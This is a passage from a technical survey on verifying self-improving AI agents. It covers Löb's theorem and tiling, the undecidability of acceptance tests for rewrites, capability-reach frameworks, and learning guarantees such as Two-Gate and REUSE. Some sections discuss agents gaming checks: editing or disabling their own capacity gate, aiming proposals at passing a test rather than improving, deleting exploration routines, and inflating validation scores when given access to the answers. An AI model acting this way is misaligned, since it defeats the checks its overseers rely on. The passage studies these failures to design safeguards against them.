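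Ahrenbach works with logics of belief and knowledge instead of formal proof. The standard logic of belief assumes positive introspection, which means that an agent that believes something also believes that it believes it. Step 2 of the proof of Löb's theorem needs the equivalent assumption for proofs, that *S* can check its own proofs. Ahrenbach's Löb-safe logics drop positive introspection. In one of them, an agent believes something only if its beliefs leave open that it knows it. Such an agent can, without contradiction, believe that its beliefs are consistent.

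That may be a reasonable model of a person, who can hold a belief without noticing, but it is less useful for a Gödel machine. Any proof system strong enough to check its own proofs has positive introspection about provability, whether or not the designer wants it. Ahrenbach presents the logics as an alternative to provability logic, in which Löb's theorem still holds, and does not apply them to an agent choosing a successor.

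### Tiling without proof

Researchers call a property of an agent *tiling* if the agent has no motive to change it in its later versions, so it repeats over time like tiles on a floor. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) drop the requirement of proof and look for tiling in agents that maximise expected utility. They build on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning.

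Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which chooses the action the agent would have wanted to commit to before it learned anything. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that decides after seeing heads will refuse. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45, so this agent would have had a reason to rewrite itself to follow that policy. An updateless agent pays without needing the rewrite.

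The first theorem concerns an agent that chooses its whole policy at once. It assumes that utility depends only on outward behaviour, an assumption much like modification-independence. For any policy that includes self-modification, a policy without it then does equally well, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because the agent makes every decision in one calculation and no version of it has to trust another.

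They want results that respect what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call the Vingean principle, that an agent must be able to trust a successor without predicting exactly what it will do. This kind of reasoning is called Vingean reflection. A chess player who could predict every move of a better player would already play as well as that player, so the weaker player has to rely on more abstract facts, such as that the better player is trying to win and is good at it.

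The main theorem therefore concerns an agent that chooses each response separately. Such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. In one example, it chooses between a red and a green button, loses its memory of the choice, and chooses again knowing that this is the second time. It gets $10 for choosing green twice, $5 for choosing red twice and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is a 0.8 probability that its other choice was red, the expected payoff is $4 for red and $2 for green, so it picks red. It might want to rewrite itself into an agent that plans both choices together.

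Demski and colleagues assume that problems like this one do not arise, that each self-modification changes only one response, and that the agent knows its own decision procedure. They then prove that the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, even though it does not know which actions it will take later. Their most demanding assumption is that the agent values its future best choice at least as highly as it would if it already knew what that choice was. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle. They describe all the results as mathematical sketches.

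To relax that assumption, an agent needs a way to be uncertain about its own calculations, which logical induction provides. Its probabilities behave like market prices that no efficient trader can exploit without limit. A logical inductor also has a form of self-trust. In the long run, if it learns only that its later self will give a claim a probability above 0.9, it gives the claim roughly that probability or more now. This trust is weaker than the principle that Löb's theorem rules out, because it offers no certainty and no guarantee by any particular date. A tiling theorem would also have to cover decisions, not just beliefs. Demski and colleagues point out that a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, which is a problem for an updateless agent that relies on its earliest beliefs. They have conjectures about how to fix this but no theorem.

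*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* studies the problem in agents that learn from repeated choices. If the agent underestimates the value of its best choice by at most ε, and the other assumptions hold, its preference for a self-modification is also at most ε. Under further conditions on learning, the average preference for self-modification over all rounds shrinks to zero.

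An average of zero may not be reassuring when a rewrite can be permanent. If the agent strongly preferred to modify itself in rounds 1, 10, 100 and so on, it would have that preference in only seven of the first million rounds, and the average would still shrink to zero. One of those rounds could be enough to replace the agent with something the theorem no longer covers.

The result also assumes that the agent treats its choices in different situations as independent. Suppose action A is worth 0.9 if the agent responds well in another situation and 0.2 if it responds badly, while action B is worth 0.8 or 0.1. A is better either way. But if the agent expects to respond badly whenever it chooses A and well whenever it chooses B, it values A at 0.2 and B at 0.8, and chooses B. *Tiling Without Omniscience* offers two ways to drop the independence assumption. The agent can settle for a weaker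 kind of optimality and check a condition on its own choices, or its designers can require it to keep exploring. The second option works only if the agent keeps its exploration routine, which a realistic agent may have reason to delete.

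## Approving rewrites by automatic test

A Gödel machine can search forever for a proof without finding one. A working coding agent needs an answer before it can continue, so engineers usually replace the proof with an acceptance test. The test can be a test suite, a reward model (a model trained to score outputs) or an automated reviewer, provided it always stops and returns yes or no. In October 2026 Moser and colleagues proved that no such test can be right about every possible rewrite.

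In their model, an agent is a program *p*, and a proposed successor is another program *q*. The true score *J*(*p*) measures how good the agent really is. No program need be able to calculate *J*, since it may depend on what the agent would do if it ran forever. The test is a program *V* that always halts. It returns *V*(*p*, *q*) = 1 to replace *p* with *q* and 0 to keep *p*. Two properties would make it reliable:

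- Soundness: if *V*(*p*, *q*) = 1, then *J*(*q*) > *J*(*p*). The test never approves a change that is not an improvement.
- Completeness: if *J*(*q*) > *J*(*p*), then *V*(*p*, *q*) = 1. The test never rejects a real improvement.

By the theorem, no test is both sound and complete, though either property is easy to get alone. A test that rejects every rewrite is sound, and one that accepts every rewrite is complete.

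### A candidate that contradicts the test

In the proof, the score *J*(*p*) is 1 if *p* halts and prints 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise. Suppose that some test *V* is sound and complete.

1. Let *p* be a program that prints 0, so *J*(*p*) = 0.
2. Let *q* be a program that computes *V*(*p*, *q*) and does the opposite. It prints 0 if the test accepts *q* and 1 if the test rejects it.
3. If the test accepts *q*, then *q* prints 0 and is no better than *p*, so the test is not sound.
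4. If the test rejects *q*, then *q* prints 1 and is better than *p*, so the test is not complete.

Like a Gödel machine, *q* has to contain a description of itself, and Kleene's recursion theorem of 1938 guarantees that such a program exists. If *f* is any computable way of turning programs into other programs, there is a program *n* that behaves exactly like *f*(*n*) (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Recursive Functions*). Here *f*(*e*) is the program "compute *V*(*p*, *e*) and print the opposite", so the theorem gives a *q* that behaves like *f*(*q*).

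The theorem has a short proof. Let *b*(*x*) be a program that runs *x* on *x*'s own text, then runs the output as a program. Let *k* be a program that turns any *x* into *f*(*b*(*x*)). Then *n* = *b*(*k*) is the program we want. It runs *k* on *k*'s own text, which produces *f*(*b*(*k*)), and then runs that output, which is *f*(*n*).

The impossibility depends on the test having to halt. If it could run forever, a test that runs *q* and accepts it if it prints 1 would be perfect for this *p* and this score. A contrary candidate built from that test would run the test, which would run the candidate, and so on without end. The candidate would never print 1, so the test would never accept it, which is the correct result.

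### How much of this is new

Rice's theorem, from the early 1950s, covers any property of what programs do, not how their code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can decide for every program whether it has the property. Once *p* is fixed, "better than *p*" is such a property. Moser and colleagues accept that their first theorem is therefore close to a restatement of Rice's. A few months earlier, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) had also proved that improvement is undecidable in general, in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*.

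Moser and colleagues' proof uses the recursion theorem to construct a particular candidate on which a given test fails. They present this as a contribution, but a well-known proof of Rice's theorem constructs such a candidate in the same way. The parts of the paper on searching for improvements and on tests with limited time are more original. The paper also comes with a version of its three main theorems in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

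The argument extends from the simple score to any score that depends only on a program's behaviour, provided that one possible behaviour scores better than another. Expected reward in an environment is such a score, so testing an agent through interaction does not avoid the problem.

### Searching, tossing coins and hiding the test

An agent needs to find only one good rewrite, so it does not need a verdict on every one. Moser and colleagues therefore consider a search procedure that receives *p* and the code of a generator, a program that produces one proposal after another. The procedure must always halt, returning an improvement if any proposal is one and otherwise reporting that it found none.

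This is also impossible. Take a generator whose first proposal is a program *q* and whose other proposals are all copies of *p*. When *q* runs, it computes what the search procedure would return for this generator, then prints 0 if the answer is *q* and 1 otherwise. If the procedure returns *q*, then *q* prints 0 and is not an improvement. Returning *p* is not an improvement either. If the procedure reports that it found no improvement, *q* prints 1, so the procedure has missed it. The recursion theorem again allows the self-reference, this time for the generator.

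The first theorem also rules out a test that tosses coins, even though a candidate cannot compute the result in advance, provided the test halts however the coins fall and gives the wrong answer with a probability of at most one third. If such a test existed, a slower program could run it on every possible sequence of tosses (eight runs for three tosses), work out the exact probability of acceptance and accept if this is at least one half. That program would toss no coins and make no mistakes, which contradicts the theorem.

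Keeping the test's code secret prevents a proposer from constructing the contrary candidate, but that candidate still exists. Secrecy may still help, because a proposer that can predict the test can aim at passing it instead of improving. However, a proposer can learn to predict even a hidden test from past verdicts or a reviewer's comments. The theorems do not cover a test that consults a person, because they assume the test is a program that always halts. Moser and colleagues take this limit as a reason to base some decisions on something outside the loop, but it is not evidence that people would judge rewrites better.

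### What a time limit restores

Engineers normally limit how long a test can run and how many proposals it considers. Moser and colleagues proved that these limits are enough to recover both guarantees for a *bounded score*, which counts a success only if the program prints 1 within *T* steps. The search procedure looks at the first *B* proposals and skips any that take too long to generate. It runs each of the others for up to *T* steps and returns the first with a higher bounded score than *p*. The procedure always halts, and any proposal it returns improves on the bounded score of *p*. If all *B* proposals are generated in time, it also finds an improvement whenever there is one among them.

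The contrary candidate no longer works if each candidate has a time limit of, say, one minute. To compute whether the search would pick it, the candidate has to run the search, which includes running itself. It cannot finish this within a minute, so its bounded score is 0.

The limits can vary from case to case, as long as the procedure can calculate them before it starts. The result also holds for agents that act in an environment, if there are finitely many actions and observations, a fixed number of steps, and a limit on the computation at each step. The probabilities and rewards must be fractions that a program can calculate. If they can be arbitrary computable real numbers, no program can always determine whether one score is strictly higher than another. A test can then accept only when it has established a gap of some fixed size between the scores.

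### Higher scores from worse agents

These guarantees concern the bounded score, and an agent that keeps raising it may be getting worse. Moser and colleagues show this with a series of updates that any sound and complete test of the bounded score would accept. With six tasks, the series looks like this:

| Version | Right within the time limit (bounded score) | Right, but too late | Wrong | Right in total (true score) |
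|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Second | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Third | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Fourth | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Each update speeds up one slow answer but makes another slow answer wrong. The test detects only the improvement, because both slow answers already counted as failures. None of the programs refers to itself or to the test, so the failure does not depend on the contrary candidate.

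In this model, the true score can never be lower than the bounded score, because an answer that is right within the time limit is also right without one. An agent that solves all six tasks in time therefore cannot have lost anything. Before that point, the loss can be more sudden than in the table. A single rewrite could replace the first version with a program that solves one task quickly and fails the other five, raising the bounded score from 0 to 1 while the true score falls from 6 to 1. If a test can also mark wrong answers as right, as a weak test suite may, the true score can fall below the test score.

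Moser and colleagues suggest repeating the evaluation from time to time with a longer time limit. In the example, the engineers would have to rerun the older versions too. The fourth version gets 3 with any time limit, so they would discover the loss from the updates only by running the first version for longer, which gets 6. It is an open question how fast such losses can grow if the proposer adapts to the schedule of longer tests.

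### What the impossibility results leave open

The first theorem shows that every test is wrong about at least one pair of programs, but not how often a real agent would propose a candidate that the test misjudges. A problem can be undecidable and still easy in nearly every case. *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* proves this for one standard type of Turing machine. An efficient procedure settles whether a program halts for a share of programs that approaches 100 per cent as the number of states grows, because in almost all of them the machine's head runs off the end of the tape. This offers little reassurance about self-improvement, since agents do not propose programs at random. An agent that keeps proposing programs until one passes may find a test's mistakes far more often than chance would.

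Designers can also give up completeness. The test might accept *q* only if it comes with a proof that *q* is better than *p*, as in a Gödel machine. This test halts and is sound if the proof system is sound, but Moser and colleagues show that it must miss infinitely many genuine improvements. To establish that *q* is better under the simple score, one has to establish that *p* does not print 1, which may mean proving that *p* runs forever. A program can list every pair for which a valid proof exists, but no program can list every pair in which *q* is in fact better. If the test missed only finitely many pairs, one could add them to the list by hand and complete it. (The Löbian obstacle is a separate reason why a proof-based test may turn down a good successor.)

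Many practical tests rely on measured scores instead. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) points out that a test that accepts any higher score can approve a worse update because of noise or reused validation data. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) requires a minimum gain and provides another one-sided guarantee by limiting the probability of accepting an update that gains less.

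Another option is to allow only programs that are guaranteed to halt. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proposes AI architectures with this guarantee. A test could then run any candidate on a finite list of tasks, wait for the answers and score them. The test would still not settle whether the candidate gives a harmful answer to any of infinitely many possible inputs.

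Undecidability results are easy to overinterpret. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) uses Rice's theorem to prove that, under certain conditions on the update, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its safety status, safe or unsafe, will stay the same after its next self-modification. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that even if a system is known to be safe now, no algorithm can determine whether it will be safe after the update unless its behaviour has stopped changing.

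The paper's own example shows that this does not follow. In the example, a program is "safe" if it halts on every input, and the update makes it run forever on every input except 0. No algorithm can tell in general whether a program's safety status will change, because none can tell which programs are safe to begin with. But if a program is known to be safe, the update is certain to make it unsafe. With other update rules, the question can be undecidable even for programs known to be safe. That would rule out only a method that works for all of them. Engineers might still be able to prove that a particular system stays safe under a particular kind of update.

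### Which tasks a successor can add

An agent that passes more tests after an update may have become better at finding solutions it could always have submitted, or it may now be able to submit solutions that the old rules would have blocked. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) distinguishes these cases using two sets of tasks. An agent's *native reach* is the set of tasks for which some solution would be accepted under its default permissions and resources. Its *closure frontier* is the set of tasks for which some solution would be accepted under any permissions and resources that the current rules allow. Both sets depend on which acceptable solutions exist, not on whether the agent finds them. The framework assumes that the final checker is sound, meaning that it accepts only correct solutions.

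Each submission includes a record, such as the final program or a log of the work. Lu proved that a successor's native reach stays inside the old frontier if two conditions hold:

- The old rules would have allowed every record that the successor may submit by default.
- Whenever the new checker accepts some solution to a task with a given record, the old checker would also have accepted some solution to that task with that record.

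If a successor can get a solution accepted for a task outside the old frontier, every record it could use to do so must violate at least one of these conditions. Otherwise the same record would have put the task inside the old frontier. Lu calls the result elementary. It is useful because it identifies what someone must show before claiming that an agent can do something fundamentally new, and a higher benchmark score does not show it.

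Lu's example is an agent that repairs small logic programs. In the smallest version, two lower gates each combine two of the four inputs, and a top gate combines their results. Each gate can be AND, OR or XOR, and all three start as AND. By default the agent may edit one lower gate, so its native reach is 3 functions. The old rules let it edit both lower gates if it has permission, so its frontier is 9. Making that permission the default raises the native reach to 9 but leaves the frontier unchanged. Only a new rule that allows edits to the top gate expands the frontier, to 27.

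One of the new functions is "the first two inputs are both 1, or the last two are". This function should give 1 on the input 1, 1, 0, 0. The second lower gate receives two 0s, so it gives 0 whether it is AND, OR or XOR. The top gate is still AND under the old rules, so it also gives 0. No search method could have produced this function under those rules.

Better search can still make a large difference without adding any tasks. With eight inputs and every gate editable, there are 2,187 possible functions. An agent that tried candidates in order needed 1,094 calls to the checker on average. One that skipped candidates already ruled out by earlier mistakes needed about 10. Both eventually solved all 2,187 tasks, so the second agent would look far more capable on a benchmark that allowed only 50 calls. (The saving in computing time is smaller, because the second agent has to do the skipping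 itself.)

Lu also proved that moving a check between the agent's scaffold and its final checker changes neither the native reach nor the frontier, so an agent that has only been reorganised does not count as more capable.

Another result covers many possible successors at once. Suppose one fixed rule determines which successors are allowed, one fixed procedure runs their checkers, and all of them have the same limits on time and memory. Then the tasks that at least one of them could get accepted belong to the same complexity class as the tasks of a single agent of this kind. A successor may go beyond its predecessor, but the whole family still fits inside one larger fixed system. This is the universal-machine argument with the fixed parts and their limits specified. The result also requires a proof that every allowed successor has a sound checker, and Lu notes that checking a successor's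 syntax cannot provide that proof.

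## Learning guarantees when the model class can grow

An acceptance test based on measured scores works only if a rewrite that does better on the test examples also tends to do better on new ones. Learning theory gives conditions under which this holds, but they normally include a hypothesis class fixed in advance, and a self-modifying learner may be able to enlarge its class.

### What a learning guarantee promises

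The standard guarantee is probably approximately correct (PAC) learnability, which assumes that every example, old or new, is drawn independently from one unknown distribution. A rule's true error is the probability that it mislabels a new example. A hypothesis class is PAC learnable if, for every tolerance ε and failure probability δ, a learner given enough examples has at least a 1 − δ probability of outputting a rule whose true error is within ε of the best in the class. The number of examples needed may depend on ε and δ, but the same number must be enough for every distribution. For example, if ε is 0.05, δ is 0.01 and the best rule mislabels 10 per cent of examples, the learner must have at least a 99 per cent chance of finding a rule that mislabels at most 15 per cent.

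A learner can measure its error on the data it has, but not its true error. For a single rule chosen beforehand, the measured error approaches the true error as the data grow. The measured error is less reliable when the learner chooses a rule after seeing the data. A rule that guesses at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of labelling ten examples correctly. Among 1,000 such rules, there is a 62 per cent chance that at least one gets all ten right, and a learner looking for the best fit will choose it.

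A guarantee for this learner needs uniform convergence, which means that with enough data the measured error of every rule in the class is simultaneously close to its true error. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, calls this a "what-you-see-is-what-you-get" guarantee. The class must be chosen before the data arrive, because a learner that could add rules afterwards could add one that memorises the labels.

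Whether a class has this property depends on its VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling them plus or minus, some rule in the class gives those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

The earlier rules, which label points on a line by the sign of a polynomial, have VC dimension *d* + 1 when the degree is at most *d*. With degree at most one, they shatter the points −0.5 and 0.5, because the constants 1 and −1 give both points the same label, while *x* and −*x* give them different labels. They cannot shatter any three points, because the labelling minus, plus, minus needs two changes of sign, so the VC dimension is 2. Counting adjustable parameters can be misleading, as Sterkenburg shows with the rules sin(α*x*), which have one parameter and an infinite VC dimension.

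Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved in 1971 that a model class has uniform convergence exactly when its VC dimension is finite. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between measured and true error is then at most a constant times √((VC dimension + log(1/δ))/*m*) for every model in the class, where *m* is the number of examples.

### The reachable family

*Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) applies this theory to a learner that can change its own model class. Wang and colleagues published a revised version in 2026 as *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*.

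In their model, the learner's state consists of the five components described earlier. An edit takes the current state and some finite evidence, such as a batch of data, and produces the next state. The learner adopts an edit if it can prove that utility will rise immediately. Unlike a Gödel machine, it ignores better edits that it might find later. The learner can calculate utility from its evidence, for example as a validation score, so it can apply this rule even though true improvement is undecidable.

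The reachable family is the union of all hypothesis classes the learner can reach under this rule. Theorem 1 states that this family is PAC learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite.

If the union of all the model classes the learner can reach has finite VC dimension, a single application of uniform convergence covers every rule the learner could ever adopt. Each rule's measured error is therefore close to its true error, whatever sequence of edits led to it.

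If the VC dimension is infinite, then for any number of examples *m* the family shatters some set of 2*m* points. If the data are drawn uniformly from these points, the learner sees at most half of them, and the others could still have any combination of labels. Averaged over all labellings, it gets half of the unseen points wrong, which is at least a quarter of all the points. For some labelling its expected error is therefore at least 25 per cent, even though some rule in the family makes no mistakes.

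Both directions are the classical theorem applied to the union, so the contribution is mainly to identify the union as the thing to measure. For example, a learner might hold exactly one polynomial and replace it at each edit. Each of its classes has VC dimension 0, since a single rule cannot give a point both labels, but the union contains every polynomial the learner could ever adopt and may shatter sets of any size. The first version of the paper put the limit on each class separately, while the revised version puts it on the union and includes a warning that limiting each class does not limit the union.

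### A learner that keeps raising its degree

Suppose a learner starts with polynomials of degree one and can raise the maximum degree by one at each edit. Every polynomial available before an edit is still available afterwards, so the best fit to the training data never gets worse. If utility measures only fit, the learner may keep raising the degree until it fits the data perfectly, which can take until degree 9,999 for 10,000 distinct points. At that degree, the VC dimension equals the number of examples, and the error bound is useless.

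Wang and colleagues prove that the growth never stops if utility also includes a bonus for a larger VC dimension. Each edit then raises utility even when the fit stays the same, so the learner accepts every edit. Theorem 1 holds without this bonus. Few designers would add such a bonus on purpose, but a score that counts the skills in an agent's library might have a similar effect.

With 10,000 validation examples, 95 per cent confidence and constants dropped, the error bound is √((11 + 3)/10,000), or about 0.04, at degree 10 and √((1,001 + 3)/10,000), or about 0.32, at degree 1,000. A polynomial that mislabels 5 per cent of the validation examples therefore has a true error of at most about 9 per cent if its degree is 10, and at most about 37 per cent if its degree is 1,000.

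A learner on a real computer always has a finite VC dimension, because with *b* bits of storage it can represent at most 2^*b* rules, and these shatter at most *b* points. But one gigabyte is 8 billion bits, so the resulting bound is useless without billions of examples. In practice, the size of the reachable family relative to the data matters more than whether the family is finite.

### The Two-Gate rule

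Wang and colleagues propose a rule called Two-Gate. Before looking at the validation data, the designers choose a reference family with VC dimension at most *K*, which must contain the learner's starting class. They calculate a bound ε on the gap between validation error and true error for every rule in this family, and choose a margin τ. The learner accepts an edit only if it passes both gates:

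- Validation: the new rule's validation error is lower than the old rule's by at least 2ε + τ.
- Capacity: the new hypothesis class lies inside the reference family.

With high probability, every accepted edit then lowers the true error by at least τ. The new rule's true error is at most its validation error plus ε, which is at most the old rule's validation error minus (ε + τ), and therefore at most the old rule's true error minus τ. The learner can use the same validation data for any number of edits, because ε bounds the gap between validation error and true error for every rule in the reference family at once.

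The final rule is also close to the best in the learner's final class. The first version of the paper claimed it was close to the best in the whole reference family, but a learner can get stuck in a poor class, and the revised version drops this claim.

Each accepted edit lowers the true error by at least τ, so at most (*R*₀ − *R*\*)/τ edits can be accepted, where *R*₀ is the initial error and *R*\* is the lowest error in the reference family. If these are 0.30 and 0.10 and τ is 0.01, the limit is 20. The validation gate allows far fewer. With ε at 0.04, each edit has to lower the validation error by 0.09. The validation error starts at no more than 0.34 and cannot go below 0.06, so at most three edits can pass. With ε at 0.32, an edit would have to lower the validation error by 0.65, and none could pass.

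In one experiment, the Two-Gate learner accepted a few early edits and then stopped, with a test loss of 0.350. A learner that kept enlarging its model class ended at 0.409.

Applying the rule to a real system requires an estimate of its capacity. The first version suggests counting a network's parameters or the functions in an agent's tool library, with a cap proportional to √*m*. For a common type of neural network with *W* parameters, the VC dimension is at most of order *W* log *W*. With *m* = 10,000 examples and all constants set to 1, the cap would be 100, which allows a network of about 30 parameters. The estimate must also bound the capacity of the union of all networks under the cap, so a valid estimate is harder to find.

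### Editing the gate

An agent that can edit the gate can raise the cap or turn it off. Another gate would have to approve that edit, and if the agent can edit that gate too, a third would have to approve those edits, and so on. Wang and colleagues end this regress by assuming that either the gate never changes or every edit the agent is allowed to make to it keeps the reachable family inside the same reference family.

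Something still has to enforce this restriction. Some edits are easy to check, such as lowering the cap from 100 to 50. Replacing the gate's code is harder to check, because the agent must show that the new program will never accept a class outside the reference family and will allow only replacements that meet the same condition. No algorithm can decide this for every program. An agent could be limited to edits that come with a proof, but the proof checker would then have to stay fixed.

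The damage depends on which gate the agent changes. If it sets τ to a large negative number, it will accept edits that make it worse, but its reachable family stays capped, so it can still learn. If it removes the cap, it may lose the learning guarantee as well. Even with a modest new cap, the bound ε may not hold if the agent chooses the cap after seeing validation results, because the bound assumes a family chosen beforehand.

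### Changes to architecture, update rule and machine

When an agent can change its architecture, Wang and colleagues apply Theorem 1 to the set of all functions that any reachable architecture can compute. If the agent can change several parts of itself, the cap has to cover their combinations, because a network and a tool library may each satisfy their own cap but together compute far more than either could alone.

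Changing the update rule cannot restore the learning guarantee for a class with infinite VC dimension, because the lower bound holds for every learning algorithm. If the VC dimension is finite, the guarantee still holds after the change as long as the learner outputs a rule that fits the training data about as well as any in its class. For learners that don't, Wang and colleagues give a bound based on stability, which measures how much the result would change if one training example were different. Let *M* be the sum of the step sizes used in training. Under smoothness conditions, the expected gap between true and training error is at most a constant times *M*e^(β*M*)/*m*, where β measures how sharply the loss curves. With β = 1, raising *M* from 1 to 2 makes the bound more than five times as large.

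This bound assumes that the learner would choose the same step sizes if one example were replaced. It therefore does not cover an agent that adjusts its training based on its results on the same data, as many self-improving agents would.

Moving a learner to a machine with strictly limited memory can destroy learnability even when the hypothesis class is simple. Wang and colleagues use the rules "plus if the number is at least *k*", one for each whole number *k*, which have VC dimension 1. Suppose the machine has only four possible states for storing what it has learned, so it can output at most four different rules. Four rules can give a number at most 16 patterns of labels, so any 17 numbers include two, say 25 and 90, for which each rule gives the same label to both. If the true rule is "plus if the number is at least 90" and the data consist of these two numbers in equal shares, the learner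 is wrong half the time, however many examples it sees.

The same argument works for any fixed number of states. But for a machine with many states, it may need extremely large numbers, so the result is more relevant to machines with severely limited memory than to ordinary computers.

### Guarantees for an unlimited class

PAC learnability has to hold for every data distribution. Large neural networks have enormous capacity and can fit images with random labels perfectly, yet the same kind of network often generalises well when the labels are real. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) argues that VC dimension cannot explain this because it measures only what a class can fit.

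Wilson prefers bounds that depend on the rule the learner ends up with. Before seeing the data, one gives each rule *h* a weight *P*(*h*), with the weights adding up to at most 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule then satisfies

true error ≤ measured error + √((log(1/*P*(*h*)) + log(1/δ))/2*m*).

Suppose a rule whose description is *n* bits long gets the weight 2^(−*n*). With 10,000 examples and 95 per cent confidence, the extra term is then about 0.06 for a 100-bit rule and 0.19 for a 1,000-bit rule, even if the class contains every possible program. Wilson cites a bound of this general kind that guarantees an error of at most 16.6 per cent on CIFAR-10, an image-recognition benchmark, for a network with millions of parameters.

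Wang and colleagues accept that very large models can generalise, but argue that a learner that keeps adopting larger model classes on finite evidence may reach a point where "no distribution-free guarantee remains available". This claim is too strong, because such a learner loses PAC learnability but can keep a weaker guarantee that also holds for every distribution.

In structural risk minimisation, the designers arrange the classes in a sequence and give the *n*th class a weight *w*(*n*), with the weights again adding up to at most 1. The learner then picks the rule with the lowest sum of training error and a penalty, which up to a constant is √((VC dimension − log *w*(*n*) − log δ)/*m*). For polynomials with *w*(*n*) = 2^(−*n*) and 10,000 examples, the penalty is about 0.05 at degree 10 and 0.41 at degree 1,000. The learner can choose any degree, however high, but it would choose degree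 1,000 over degree 10 only if that lowered the training error by at least 0.37.

The learner's true error then comes close to that of the best rule in the whole union, but how close depends on which class contains that rule, so nobody can say in advance how many examples will be enough. Sterkenburg cites a theorem that a family is learnable in this weaker sense exactly when it is a countable union of classes with finite VC dimension. On a digital computer, edits and data have finite descriptions, so a learner can reach only countably many classes. The polynomial learner therefore meets the theorem's condition, as does any such learner whose individual classes have finite VC dimension. But the learner has to apply the penalty. Sterkenburg proves that simply picking the rule that best fits the data never gives this guarantee when the union has infinite VC dimension.

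These methods let the class grow but require the designers to fix the weights before seeing the data. An agent that could revise them afterwards could give a high weight to a rule that memorises the data. The weights also favour some classes over others, which can worsen the results if the designers guess badly.

*A Novel Data-Dependent Learning Paradigm for Large Hypothesis Classes* (Pour and Ben-David, 2025) describes a learner that does not use the weights. It trains on subsets of the data and checks the results on the remainder. Its error bound depends on the logarithm of the number of available classes that behave differently on a given number of points. This number is small for polynomials, because every degree from *m* − 1 upwards can produce every labelling of *m* points, which leaves at most *m* distinguishable classes.

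Pour and Ben-David construct a collection of classes for which, at any sample size, standard structural risk minimisation does no better than guessing on some distribution. Their learner's error approaches zero on this collection as the data grow, but its error bound has an extra factor of log² *m* inside the square root. With constants dropped, the bound is about 0.42 for polynomials of degree 10 and 10,000 examples, so standard structural risk minimisation gives the more useful guarantee at that size.

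One can weaken the requirement further by letting the speed of learning depend on the unknown distribution. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (2020) shows that some classes that are not PAC learnable then become learnable, with an error that falls exponentially. It presents this as a complement to PAC theory, but a rate that depends on an unknown distribution is of limited use to an agent deciding whether to accept an edit today.

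### Limiting what the agent learns from the test

Validation data that the agent has never used can give an accurate estimate of a single rule's error, whatever class the rule came from. Two-Gate needs a capacity limit because it reuses the same data, and later edits may depend on earlier results.

Overfitting of this kind can be severe with small validation sets. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) describes tests of GEPA, an optimiser for language-model programs. When GEPA started from its own best program and used 16 validation items, the reported gains were 25 points on each of two tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* reports a similar failure in an agent that could change only its memory and how it selected evidence. When 20 examples were reused for both proposing and testing edits,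 the agent's validation score rose by 24 points on average, but its gains on separate test data diverged from this.

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, limit the information that reaches the agent without restricting its hypothesis class. Under their method, REUSE, the agent learns only which candidate was accepted, if any, and never sees the scores. Its next candidates depend on the validation data only through the history of these decisions. One can therefore list all possible histories and account for every candidate that could arise, even if the agent can write any program.

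Suppose the agent proposes eight candidates per round and has had two accepted in the first ten rounds. There are 45 ways to place the two acceptances and 64 ways to choose the winners, which makes 2,880 possible histories and 23,040 possible candidates in round 11. With a total error probability of 5 per cent, REUSE allows each comparison an error probability of about 1.4 in a billion. If half of that is used to test whether the candidate is better, a candidate that solves everything the current version solves must also solve at least 31 more tasks. The required improvement grows as the run continues.

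In 200-round experiments, a language model proposed changes to a classifier, and REUSE and competing methods decided which to accept. Up to 20.7 per cent of the changes accepted by the competing methods were not real improvements. REUSE accepted no such changes, and its final performance was within 0.04 percentage points of the best competitors.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, used the same idea to investigate why research agents often overfit less than the worst case allows. One agent searched for a good model using validation scores. Another then tried to reproduce the result from the training data and a short prompt, without the validation data. Across eight datasets, prompts of 32 tokens (pieces of words) were largely enough. The number of possible short prompts is limited, which limits how much information they can carry about the validation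 data. Agents that received only one bit of feedback per attempt ("improved" or "not improved") did at least as well as those that received full scores.

The result changed when Bertran and colleagues gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10 per cent better than that on held-out data, and the advantage disappeared when another agent worked from a short prompt. A guarantee based on limited feedback therefore depends on access control, because a coding agent that can open the file of validation answers does not satisfy the guarantee's assumptions.

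All these guarantees also assume that the examples come independently from one distribution. An agent that chooses its own tasks can break this assumption even if its model class stays fixed, for instance by choosing more of the bugs it already knows how to fix. Wang and colleagues note that changing or self-selected data would need different tools, such as corrections for distribution shift. Those corrections are harder to make when the agent's own edits cause the shift.

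## When the agent's categories for the world change

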